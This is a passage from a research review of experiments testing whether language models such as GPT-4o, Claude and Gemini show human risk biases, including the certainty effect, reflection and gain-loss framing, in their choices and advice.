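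However, the independence questions may be too easy to reveal a certainty effect. In Tak and colleagues' example, the model is told to maximise its monetary gain and must choose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The $30 option is never worse and usually better, so an agent that follows prospect theory would choose it too. Choosing the $20 option would therefore be a mistake rather than a sign of the certainty effect, and a model could choose correctly despite having a strong certainty effect.

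Another experiment in the same paper gives more evidence about certainty. Tak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B choose between sure amounts and gambles without telling it what to maximise. With reasoning switched on, its choices followed expected value closely, and its fitted probability weights were close to the stated probabilities. Prospect theory attributes the certainty effect to distorted weights, so this suggests that the model showed little or no certainty effect. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not pair each choice with a scaled-down version.

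Buchanan and Foster also report violations of "independence", but they mean the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a model chooses asset A over asset B with odds of three to one, adding a third asset that is plainly worse than one of them should leave those odds unchanged. In their tests of twelve models, adding such an asset could shift the odds. This was one of the two weakest results among their six measures of rationality. The other was on whether models valued an asset the same when it moved to a different position in the list.

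The independence axiom of expected utility and the independence of irrelevant alternatives do not imply each other. For example, an agent that values gambles by prospect theory and makes errors of a fixed size violates the first but satisfies the second. Buchanan and Foster also describe each asset by its expected return and standard deviation, so there are no probabilities to scale down. Their results are evidence that irrelevant context affects models' choices, but not that models overvalue certainty.

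Some tests of rationality do not involve independence in either sense. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1 in each of four domains, including risk. That score measures whether some utility function could explain the choices, and the function need not weight outcomes by their probabilities. GPT-3.5 could therefore score almost perfectly on this test and still fail the Allais problem.

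Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, put linked common ratio and common consequence questions to people rather than to language models. In their study, 267 adults in the United States each made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted 13 further choices by each person, using either the earlier choices or the written instructions. It was right 74% of the time with the choices and 71% with the instructions.

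The first set of questions gave each participant four chances to violate independence, in either direction. A quarter never did, and 23% did so three or four times. Claude's accuracy fell with each additional violation, by 2.6 percentage points when it worked from choices and by 4.1 points when it worked from instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that preferences that violate independence are harder to put into words. The results do not show whether Claude itself has a certainty effect, because it was predicting what others would choose. Claude also gets credit for reproducing a person's violation, which is the opposite of how a consistency test is scored.

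### Gemma's preferences in the probability triangle

A pair of choices tests the independence axiom only for the gambles in that pair. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) instead mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, over every gamble with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. They made the map as a step towards steering the model's attitude to risk.

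Their map is a Marschak–Machina triangle. A gamble over three fixed prizes needs only two numbers, the chance q of the worst prize and the chance p of the best, because the rest is the chance of the middle one. With q on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis, every gamble is a point in a triangle, and the corners are the three prizes for certain. An indifference curve joins gambles that the agent values equally. Set u($0) = 0, u($100) = 1 and u($50) = m. The expected utility of a gamble is then

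p + m × (1 − p − q)

To keep expected utility constant, each extra point of q requires m/(1 − m) extra points of p. That ratio is the same everywhere in the triangle, so the indifference curves are straight and parallel. A risk-neutral agent has m = 0.5 and curves with a slope of 1, and a more cautious agent has steeper ones.

In the triangle, each pair of options in a common ratio test marks the ends of a line segment. The two segments are parallel, so parallel indifference curves give the same preference in both pairs. A certainty effect requires curves that are steeper near the certain $50 and flatter towards the certain $0. Economists call this pattern fanning out, and cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, predicts it.

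Zhu and colleagues had Gemma make 3,000 choices between two gambles at temperature 1. One was the gamble it had chosen last time, and the other was drawn at random from the triangle. The order of the two was randomised, and the prompt included no history of earlier choices. If the model tends to keep gambles in proportion to how much it values them, the gambles it keeps will cluster where its preference is strongest. The resulting map did not resemble the predictions of either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory.

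This is weak evidence against prospect theory, because Zhu and colleagues compared the map by eye with a picture drawn from preset parameters, and other parameters would give a different picture. It is somewhat stronger evidence against expected utility, whose curves are straight and parallel for any value of m, but smoothing 3,000 choices into a map could make straight lines look curved. The map was also much coarser when Zhu and colleagues instead asked Gemma what it would pay for each gamble. Random gambles almost never make one prize certain, so the map provides little evidence about the certainty effect itself.

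### Why a failed pair need not be a human-like bias

Puutio and Do tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a model they call GPT-Mini and DeepSeek on tasks that included Allais-type lotteries. The models violated independence 36% of the time on average. Puutio and Do described the irrationality across their tests as "strikingly human-like", but a violation rate alone can't support that description.

The rate of violations doesn't show their direction. If an experimenter drew separate answers from the GPT-3 probabilities that Binz and Schulz reported, about 43% of answer pairs would violate independence in the Allais problem and about 38% in the problem with gains of 3,000 and 4,000. In the Allais problem, about 31% of pairs would violate it in the usual human direction and 13% in the reverse direction. In the other problem, about 16% would violate it in the usual human direction and 22% in the reverse.

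The rate also does not distinguish a bias from inconsistent answering. A model would fail half of all pairs if it chose at random, or if it always picked the first option listed and the experimenter randomised the order separately for each choice. Tak and colleagues found similar behaviour in the version of Olmo 3 7B that does not reason first, which largely followed the order of the options in a test with unknown probabilities. A model with no bias could also violate independence in 36% of pairs, equally often in each direction, if it chose the safer option 76% of the time in both problems and its answers were independent. This ambiguity matters most for conversational models, because Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models are generally more decisive and more consistent, among both open models and the leading commercial ones.

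Arithmetic mistakes can produce a violation in either direction. An agent that maximises expected value should choose the 4,000 gamble both times, since 3,200 is more than 3,000 and 800 is more than 750. If it miscalculates 80% of 4,000 as 2,800, it will take the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000, which looks like the certainty effect. If it gets the first calculation right but miscalculates 20% of 4,000 as 700, it will produce the reverse violation. Reading the model's calculations could expose such errors, although a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

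Comparing models with people is also complicated. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility on the same people. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with more basic failures, such as inconsistent rankings or choosing a plainly worse option. A useful test of a model would therefore include a question with an obviously better option, repeat each problem, and report the two directions of violation separately. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) similarly varies the structure of the St. Petersburg game, a bet with an infinite expected value for which people will pay only a modest sum. This tests whether a model that gives a human-like price also responds coherently to the changes.

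A model can pass the test without having good judgement. One that always chose the larger prize, however small its chance, would pass both the common ratio and the Allais versions every time. Andrews points out that choices can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still serve a terrible objective.

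## The reflection effect in language models

In a 2022 test, GPT-3's attitude to risk reversed when gains became losses. In Binz and Schulz's results for the problems with outcomes of 3,000 and 4,000, GPT-3 was 41 percentage points less likely to choose the sure option for losses than for gains, compared with 72 points for the people who answered in 1979. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, however, does not list reflection among the effects found in GPT-3. Results for later models are harder to interpret, because the best-known test changes more than whether the outcomes are gains or losses, and the most recent one reports gains and losses together.

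### A gain and a loss with the same outcome

Bini and colleagues put sixteen questions from classic experiments to twelve models, 100 times each, in 2024. They took three models from each of four families:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o
- Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus
- Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro
- Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B

Six questions concern preferences and ten concern beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample. The first preference question is the 1979 pair of problems. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between gaining $500 for sure and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final totals are the same in both problems.

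If W is the agent's existing wealth, the sure option is better in both problems when

u(W + 1,500) > ½ × u(W + 1,000) + ½ × u(W + 2,000)

Once the gift is included, both problems have the same final outcomes, so an agent that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer the sure option in one and the gamble in the other. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. Prospect theory predicts this switch if people ignore the gift. With the 1992 parameters, the sure gain has a value of 237 and the gamble 184, while the sure loss has a value of −534 and the gamble −446.

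A model therefore switches only if its risk attitude differs between gains and losses and it also fails to count the gift, so the pair mixes reflection with framing. A model with a strong reflection effect would pass if it added the gift to its total, and so would a model that always chose the sure option.

Two other questions test parts of prospect theory. One is whether to accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The other is a choice between a 0.1% chance of $5,000 and a sure $5, followed by the same choice with losses. Bini and colleagues give exact figures for the largest recent model in each family.

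| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift pair | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% rational |
| Win $110 or lose $100 | 100% rational | 66% human-like, 34% rational | 88% human-like, 12% rational | 100% rational |
| 0.1% chance of $5,000, as a gain and as a loss | 92% rational, 8% other | 100% other | 100% other | 28% rational, 72% other |

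Three of the four models switched in the gift pair every time, even though both problems were in the same prompt. The reply template may have contributed, because it put the choice before the explanation. A model therefore had to answer the first problem before writing out any calculation.

The 100% result is also weaker than it looks, because a risk-neutral agent loses nothing by switching between options of equal expected value. GPT-4 could have been almost indifferent and picked an option based on the wording. Offering a sure $450 or $550 instead of $500 would show how much expected value a model gives up to switch.

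### What the scoring counts as rational

Bini and colleagues count a model as rational in the gift pair only if it chooses the sure option both times, so a consistent risk seeker is classed as "other". The reason for this rule appears in their instructions for making models more rational, where they tell the model to use a "globally concave utility function", although expected utility theory does not require one.

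This makes no difference to the gift pair for the four largest models, since none of their answers fell under "other". It matters much more for the $5,000 question, where most answers did. Bini and colleagues explain their coding for the gift pair but not for this question. If they applied the same rule, the label does not show whether Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gambled both times, which is steady risk seeking, or took the sure $5 and then risked losing $5,000 to avoid losing $5, which is the opposite of what most people do.

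The $5,000 question also can't show that a model is inconsistent the way the gift pair can. It has no gift, so the gain and loss versions lead to different outcomes. Someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance would gamble on the gain and accept the sure loss, and a utility function that is convex above present wealth and concave below it allows this. The $110 bet can't show inconsistency either, because it is a single choice. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts it only if its total wealth is above $1,100, so turning it down can be consistent.

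### Newer and larger models

Bini and colleagues' main finding is that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across all the families, answers from the newer generation were 23 percentage points less likely to be rational than those from the older one, and 27 points more likely to be human-like. Answers from larger models were 33 points less likely to be rational than those from smaller models of the same generation. They were also 22 points more likely to be human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant. On the belief questions, by contrast, newer and larger models were more often right.

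This is fairly weak evidence about reflection because the figures pool all six preference questions, and only two of them change the sign of a payoff. The six include one about waiting a day for money and one about unknown probabilities. The scoring of the gift pair also rewards caution, so a model could become "less rational" simply by taking more risks. The comparison of model sizes has a problem too, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 even though it is newer and scores higher on the general knowledge benchmark they list.

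### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models by starting the prompt with a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4 percentage points. On the three prospect-theory questions alone, the share of rational answers also rose by 4 points, and the share of human-like answers fell by 3. Asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 4 points.

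Each model also reported its confidence and whether its reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. With the rational-investor sentence, models were 11 percentage points more likely to report analytical reasoning, and answers with that report were 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. The sentence's effect almost disappeared once Bini and colleagues controlled for both reports, which they take as evidence of how the sentence works. However, the models gave these reports after choosing, so the reports may describe the answer rather than explain it.

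Longer instructions did no better than the single sentence. One version added a four-step procedure: list the possible levels of wealth, calculate the utility of each with a concave function, weight the utilities by probability, and add them up. A model that followed these steps would have to choose the sure option in both questions of the gift pair. Yet rational answers to the prospect-theory questions were 10 points less common with this version than with the single sentence, though the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

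Another version added a summary of the 1979 article and told the model to avoid the mistakes it describes. This lowered rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20, again compared with the single sentence. Bini and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to handle. Describing the typical human choices may also have made the models more likely to repeat them.

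### Tests that change only the sign

*Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, a student research poster by Chen, Domingo and Hayes from Binghamton University, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on a much larger set of 380 problems. Each problem offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble of equal expected value, such as a sure loss of $10 against a 10% chance of losing $100. The sure amounts ranged from −$10 to $10 and the probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each model answered every problem 50 times in each of three wordings, one of which described the options as buckets of tickets.

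GPT-4o was strongly risk averse for gains in two of the wordings, and it gambled more often when the problems involved losses, which matches the reflection effect at least in direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results depended more on the wording, and it favoured the option labelled J whatever the problem. Because the researchers assigned the letters at random, this bias would pull its choices towards 50-50 and hide part of any real preference.

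Other tests find that models treat gains and losses differently, but not as mirror images. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted prospect theory separately to the choices about gains and losses made by Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. The curvature parameter was 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, and the probability-weighting parameter was 1.00 for gains and 0.80 for losses, where 1 means no distortion. Qwen was therefore close to risk neutral about gains and somewhat less so about losses. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that even two versions of one model can have opposite risk attitudes, with GPT-4 risk averse for losses and GPT-4 Turbo risk seeking.

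The most recent data come from June 2026. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. For each model they simulated 30 participants, each of whom made 30 choices with only gains, 30 with only losses and 30 that mixed the two. The two options usually had different expected values, unlike in the tests above. The table shows how often each model gambled across all three types of choice.

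| Model | When the gamble had the higher expected value | When it had the lower expected value | When the two were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 21% | 23% |
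| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 23% | 11% |

Marks and Vollberg do not report gains and losses separately, but their figures still limit how large the reflection effect could be in some of these models. A model that showed the effect as people did in 1979 would often turn down a better gamble for a sure gain and take a worse gamble to avoid a sure loss. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 almost never did either. Even if all the worse gambles GPT-5.2 took were in loss-only choices, it would have taken less than about a tenth of the worse gambles offered there.

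When the two options had equal expected values, however, the pooled figures could hide a complete reversal. Judging by how Marks and Vollberg drew their amounts, roughly 40% of these ties should involve only losses. A model that took every sure gain, gambled on every loss and declined every mixed gamble would therefore gamble on about 40% of ties, close to the 38% for Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. A model that gambled on 38% of ties regardless of sign would produce nearly the same pooled figure. This matters for comparisons with the earlier studies, because the gift pair and all 380 of the poster's problems are ties.

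Marks and Vollberg define the reflection effect as a value function that is concave for gains and convex for losses. In one table, their fitted curves have this shape for all nine models. This doesn't answer whether the models show the effect, because the fits use only the mixed gambles, in which the sure option is always £0. The fits therefore include no choice between a gamble and a sure gain or a sure loss.

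### Low probabilities

In the fourfold pattern, these attitudes reverse at low probabilities, and people seek risk for gains and avoid it for losses. *Human Behavioral Models Using Utility Theory and Prospect Theory* (2022) quotes Tversky and Kahneman's view that this pattern is prospect theory's most distinctive implication.

The 1992 formulas show how small the probability must be. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p, and the sure option is its expected value, p × x. Among gains, the gamble has the higher value when

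w(p) × x^0.88 > (p × x)^0.88, so w(p) > p^0.88

For losses, the inequality is reversed. With the median parameters, the preferred option changes at a probability of about 24% for both gains and losses. A test of the low-probability half therefore needs probabilities below that, preferably well below, because the predicted preference is weak near the boundary.

The 0.1% chance in Bini and colleagues' $5,000 question is far below it. The formulas give the gamble a value of 26 against 4 for the sure $5, and −34 against −9 when both are losses, so prospect theory clearly predicts that people will gamble for the gain and accept the sure loss. None of the 400 answers from the four largest models followed this pattern, although three of those models had given the human answer to the gift pair every time. This is only one question, but the result suggests that these models had not acquired the whole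 human pattern.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) report a broader test in the February 2026 version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model $50 each, and described 100 closed boxes. Some boxes held $50 in the gain version, or a loss of $50 in the loss version, and the rest held nothing. Each model had to state the sure amount it considered as good as receiving the contents of one box drawn at random. The share of boxes holding a gain or loss rose from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points.

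GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku showed the fourfold pattern. The three stronger models more often answered with the expected value. They showed the pattern most clearly when the prompt told them they were very bad at maths.

A second condition, which Horton and colleagues took from an experiment on people by the economist Ryan Oprea, casts doubt on whether the pattern reflects an attitude to risk. All the boxes are opened and the participant receives their average, so if 10 of the 100 boxes hold $50, the payment is exactly $5. There is no risk, and valuing the boxes at any other amount is a mistake. Oprea's participants still showed the fourfold pattern, and so did the models whenever they showed it with the random draw. This suggests that the models' answers came from approximating a calculation rather than from a preference for long shots. Critics of Oprea argue that participants misread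 the second condition as a lottery, and a model might do the same. Horton and colleagues think the effect of the maths instructions makes this unlikely, but they accept that only new data from people can settle the dispute.

There is little other evidence on low probabilities. The Binghamton poster included probabilities from 5% upwards, but its written conclusions combine all the gains into one group and all the losses into another. Ge and colleagues include one low-probability pair, but their consistency score can't show which way a model switched.

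Researchers have hardly tested the low-probability half of the pattern, and none of the tests that offer a sure option at low probabilities covers a model released in 2026. Marks and Vollberg used only 50:50 gambles, as did Mikaelson and colleagues, whose November 2026 study covers some of the newest models. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge the gap and consider it important for safety, because the most concerning choices may involve a very small chance of an extreme gain or of a plan backfiring.

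## Gain and loss wording in choices and advice

Loss wording makes language models more willing to take risks in some tests and more cautious in others. When a model chooses between a sure option and a gamble, describing the outcomes as losses makes it gamble more often, as it does with people. Psychologists call this risky-choice framing. When a user asks whether to go ahead with a single risky plan, giving the chance of failure instead of the chance of success makes the model more likely to advise against it. This resembles attribute framing, in which people rate a treatment more highly when told its survival rate is 85% than when told its mortality rate is 15%.

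The most detailed recent evidence comes from a study of choices in November 2026 and a study of advice in October 2026.

### Choices between a sure option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. All six models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers switched off Gemini's reasoning step to ensure this. None of the models was new when the study was done. The three GPT models, for example, date from between July 2024 and April 2025.

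The scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, 600 pieces of equipment in a storm, 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire, or a $600,000 reserve fund. In each, the sure option saves a third, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble succeeds one time in three, so the two options have the same expected value. In the wildfire and fund scenarios, the prompt gives only a range of 10% to 50% for the chance of success. Neither option is therefore clearly a mistake based on the scenario text alone.

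The main comparison presents each scenario in both gain and loss wording, with 120 runs per wording. The table shows how often each model chose the sure option under each wording, with the framing gap in brackets. The columns show how many information cards the model could open before choosing.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% (62) | 100% / 89% (11) | 100% / 94% (6) | 100% / 96% (4) |
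| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% (41) | 99% / 84% (15) | 100% / 91% (9) | 100% / 94% (6) |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% (69) | 98% / 97% (2) | 99% / 93% (7) | 100% / 90% (10) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% (27) | 98% / 81% (17) | 100% / 91% (9) | 98% / 92% (7) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% (79) | 99% / 55% (44) | 99% / 71% (28) | 99% / 68% (32) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% (60) | 96% / 60% (36) | 98% / 38% (59) | 100% / 34% (66) |

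With no cards, the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points, all in the usual human direction. Four of the six gaps were larger than the 50-point gap in the 1981 disease problem. Most of the variation came from the loss wording, because under gain wording every model took the sure option at least 83% of the time.

### Reading more before choosing

The seven cards cover cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card has one line about each option. A model saw the card names, selected cards to read up to a limit of two, three or four, and then chose an option. The models nearly always read as many cards as the limit allowed.

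All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none, but only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit fell within Chandramouli and Gernand's 10-point threshold for passing. These were GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. Ten combinations still showed a clear effect of wording, and six were inconclusive.

When models could open four cards instead of two, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points for Qwen3 and by 30 for GPT-4o-mini. One possible explanation is that the extra cards included the Benefits card, the only one that points to an advantage of the gamble. GPT-4o-mini opened that card in 41% of runs when it could open two cards and in 86% when it could open four. But GPT-4.1's rate rose from 12% to 82%, and its gap shrank. The Benefits card therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the study gives no other.

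The remaining gaps also came from different scenarios in different models. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. With cards, they took the sure option in 73% and 66% of runs of that scenario, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps were between 0 and 3 points. The outbreak scenario closely resembles the original disease problem, so the models may have recognised it from their training data, though they may also have responded to the mention of deaths. GPT-4o-mini had its largest gap on money. It took the sure option in all 90 runs when the prompt described the reserve fund as preserved, and in 19 of 90 when it described the fund as lost. A researcher who used only the disease problem would overstate how often wording sways GPT-4.1 and would miss GPT-4o-mini's largest gap.

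### Why a smaller gap may not mean less sensitivity

Most of the details the cards add count against the gamble, which takes longer to show results, has more side effects, and harms more people if it fails. The models also tended to open the Worst case and Reliability cards, which repeat the gamble's downside. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that this could shrink the gap by itself.

Suppose that switching from gain to loss wording divides the odds of choosing the sure option by eight. A model that chooses it 95% of the time under gain wording has odds of 19 to 1. Under loss wording the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1, or 70%, a gap of 25 points. Now suppose the cards make the sure option more attractive, and the model chooses it 99% of the time under gain wording. The odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 12 to 1 under loss wording, or 93%, and the gap is only 6 points. Wording has the same effect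 on the odds in both cases, but the same change in odds moves a percentage less when it is close to 100%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this account closely. In Chandramouli and Gernand's regression, loss wording cut its odds of choosing the sure option to about an eighth, both with no cards and with four, while the gap between the two wordings fell from 27 points to 7. The cards seem to have made the model more likely to choose the sure option without weakening the effect of wording on the odds. For Qwen3, by contrast, the estimated effect on the odds was itself small and not statistically significant with two cards.

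When a model always gives the same answer, its choices can completely hide a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study from October, tested Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In an edited version of a framing task, all 1,000 of Jev's answers favoured certainty, so its choices showed no framing gap. But loss wording still lowered the probability of the risky option, by 14 points when the certain option came first and by 7 points when it came second. This is the opposite of the usual human pattern, in which loss wording makes people more willing to take risks.

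Another problem with the card experiment is that the prompt format changed along with the information. A model answered immediately when there were no cards, but when cards were available it first chose which ones to read and then answered in a second turn. That extra turn could explain some of the large drop between no cards and two. The format stays the same from two cards to four, so those comparisons avoid this problem, although a higher limit also changes which cards a model reads.

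The comparison with people is weak. In October 2026, 198 students at Pennsylvania State University answered the four original scenarios and could open up to four cards in each. When they opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened two or more, there was no clear difference. But the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios. The students also decided how much to read, and they opened all four cards in 54% of gain decisions and 34% of loss decisions. Topic, tiredness or loss of interest could explain the pattern as well as wording could, so the results are not evidence that reading more protects people from framing.

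### Advice about a single risky plan

For their study of advice, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 draft 288 situations, then selected and refined 240 of them, 60 in each of four areas: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's start-up. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third, neutral wording gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Each situation appears in all three wordings with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts. For each prompt, the model must advise the user by answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

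Switching from gain to loss wording changed the seven models' recommendations in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%) but flipped them between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%). The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 cases), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases). These two shifts, both one step less favourable under loss wording, make up 92% of all changes, a one-sided pattern that random variation would not produce.

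| Model | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Wording changed the advice of two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in about a third of cases. So although Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models are insensitive to gain-loss presentation when choosing between gambles, this doesn't seem to carry over to advice.

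The wording also changed the explanations that came with the recommendations. Three people who did not know which wording a model had seen rated 140 pairs of answers on five-point scales. They judged that answers to loss wording presented the plan as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and directed the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23). The answers did not differ significantly in how certain they sounded. The models' own risk ratings also rose under loss wording, most when the plan was likely to fail. They rose by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%.

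Ordinary variation between answers explains only a small part of this. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts for 32 of the situations in a conversational style and ran each three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7% of comparisons, compared with 34% for opposite wordings. The rates for single models are less stable than the overall rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6% of cases on the full benchmark but in 14.1% on the conversational prompts, so small differences between models are not reliable.

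### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same 32 situations and three models. One, probability canonicalisation, rewrites the user's probability in a standard form before it reaches the model. Both "a 60% chance that it will" and "a 40% chance that it will not" become the same sentence, which gives a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome.

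The other remedy keeps the user's wording and adds an instruction for the model to work out both probabilities before giving advice, base its recommendation on them and the facts regardless of the phrasing, and point out any necessary information that is missing.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Extra risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 36.8% | 0.95% | 0.36 |
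| Conversational | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Conversational, with instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Conversational, canonicalised | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Canonicalisation cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which the models' answers vary on identical prompts. This is expected, because the method makes the gain and loss prompts identical. The result is evidence that rewriting the input works, but it doesn't mean that the models have become less sensitive to wording.

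The instruction removed about two-fifths of the disagreement above the 7% baseline. It leaves the original wording in the prompt and relies on the model to ignore it. These models can easily subtract 40 from 100, so a failure to calculate probably does not explain the remaining disagreement. Canonicalisation is therefore a better choice than an instruction for a developer who can rewrite the question.

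However, canonicalisation needs a stated probability with a clear complement, so it can't help a user who writes only that a plan will probably fail. The standard sentence also puts the positive outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the reverse order. They also point out that consistent advice can still be bad. Canonicalisation removes the disagreement but doesn't show which of the two original recommendations was better.

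### Whether "200 saved" means the same as "400 will die"

These results count as inconsistency only if the two wordings describe the same thing, and several psychologists argue that ordinary readers take them to describe different things.

One argument is that a reader could reasonably take the number in the sure option as a minimum. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so it could mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" could likewise mean that at least 400 will die, which leaves at most 200 survivors. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions. On this reading, the sure option is at least as good as the gamble under gain wording and no better under loss wording. Someone who maximises the expected number of survivors would then switch the way people do, without any inconsistency.

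The psychologist David Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" to the options. Simmons and Nelson (2013) report in *Exactly* that 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure option under the original gain wording and 26% under the loss wording. With "exactly" 200 saved or "exactly" 400 deaths, the shares were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". They also report that in a colleague's yearly classroom version, which uses "exactly", 63% chose to save 200 for sure and 25% chose to let 400 die, based on 250 students over two years.

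Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both the good and bad parts of each outcome. Earlier studies usually found that this eliminated the framing effect, but those studies were small. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) compared 81 variants whose options mentioned the good part, the bad part or both, and found that incomplete descriptions produce part of the effect.

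In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) then repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. With the standard descriptions, 24% chose the gamble under gain wording and 48% under loss wording. With complete descriptions, which state how many people are saved and how many are not, 25% chose it under gain wording and 35% under loss wording, so the gap fell from about 24 points to 10. DeKay suggests that some of the remaining effect comes from the strength of the words, since "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved".

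The "at least" reading therefore seems to explain some of the human effect, perhaps more than half, but not all of it. Part of a model's gap on the classic wording may likewise reflect this reading rather than inconsistency.

### What a choice of words can tell a listener

Another argument is that the two wordings, though logically equivalent, carry different information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to describe a strong research team by its successes than by its failures. It is therefore sensible for listeners to draw inferences from the choice of wording.

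One experiment suggests that such inferences help produce attribute framing. People rated a basketball player more highly when they read that the player "made 40% of shots" than when they read "missed 60% of shots". Those who read "made" also tended to infer that typical players score less often. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores. These knowledgeable people showed the usual effect on a medical question, so they weren't immune to framing in general.

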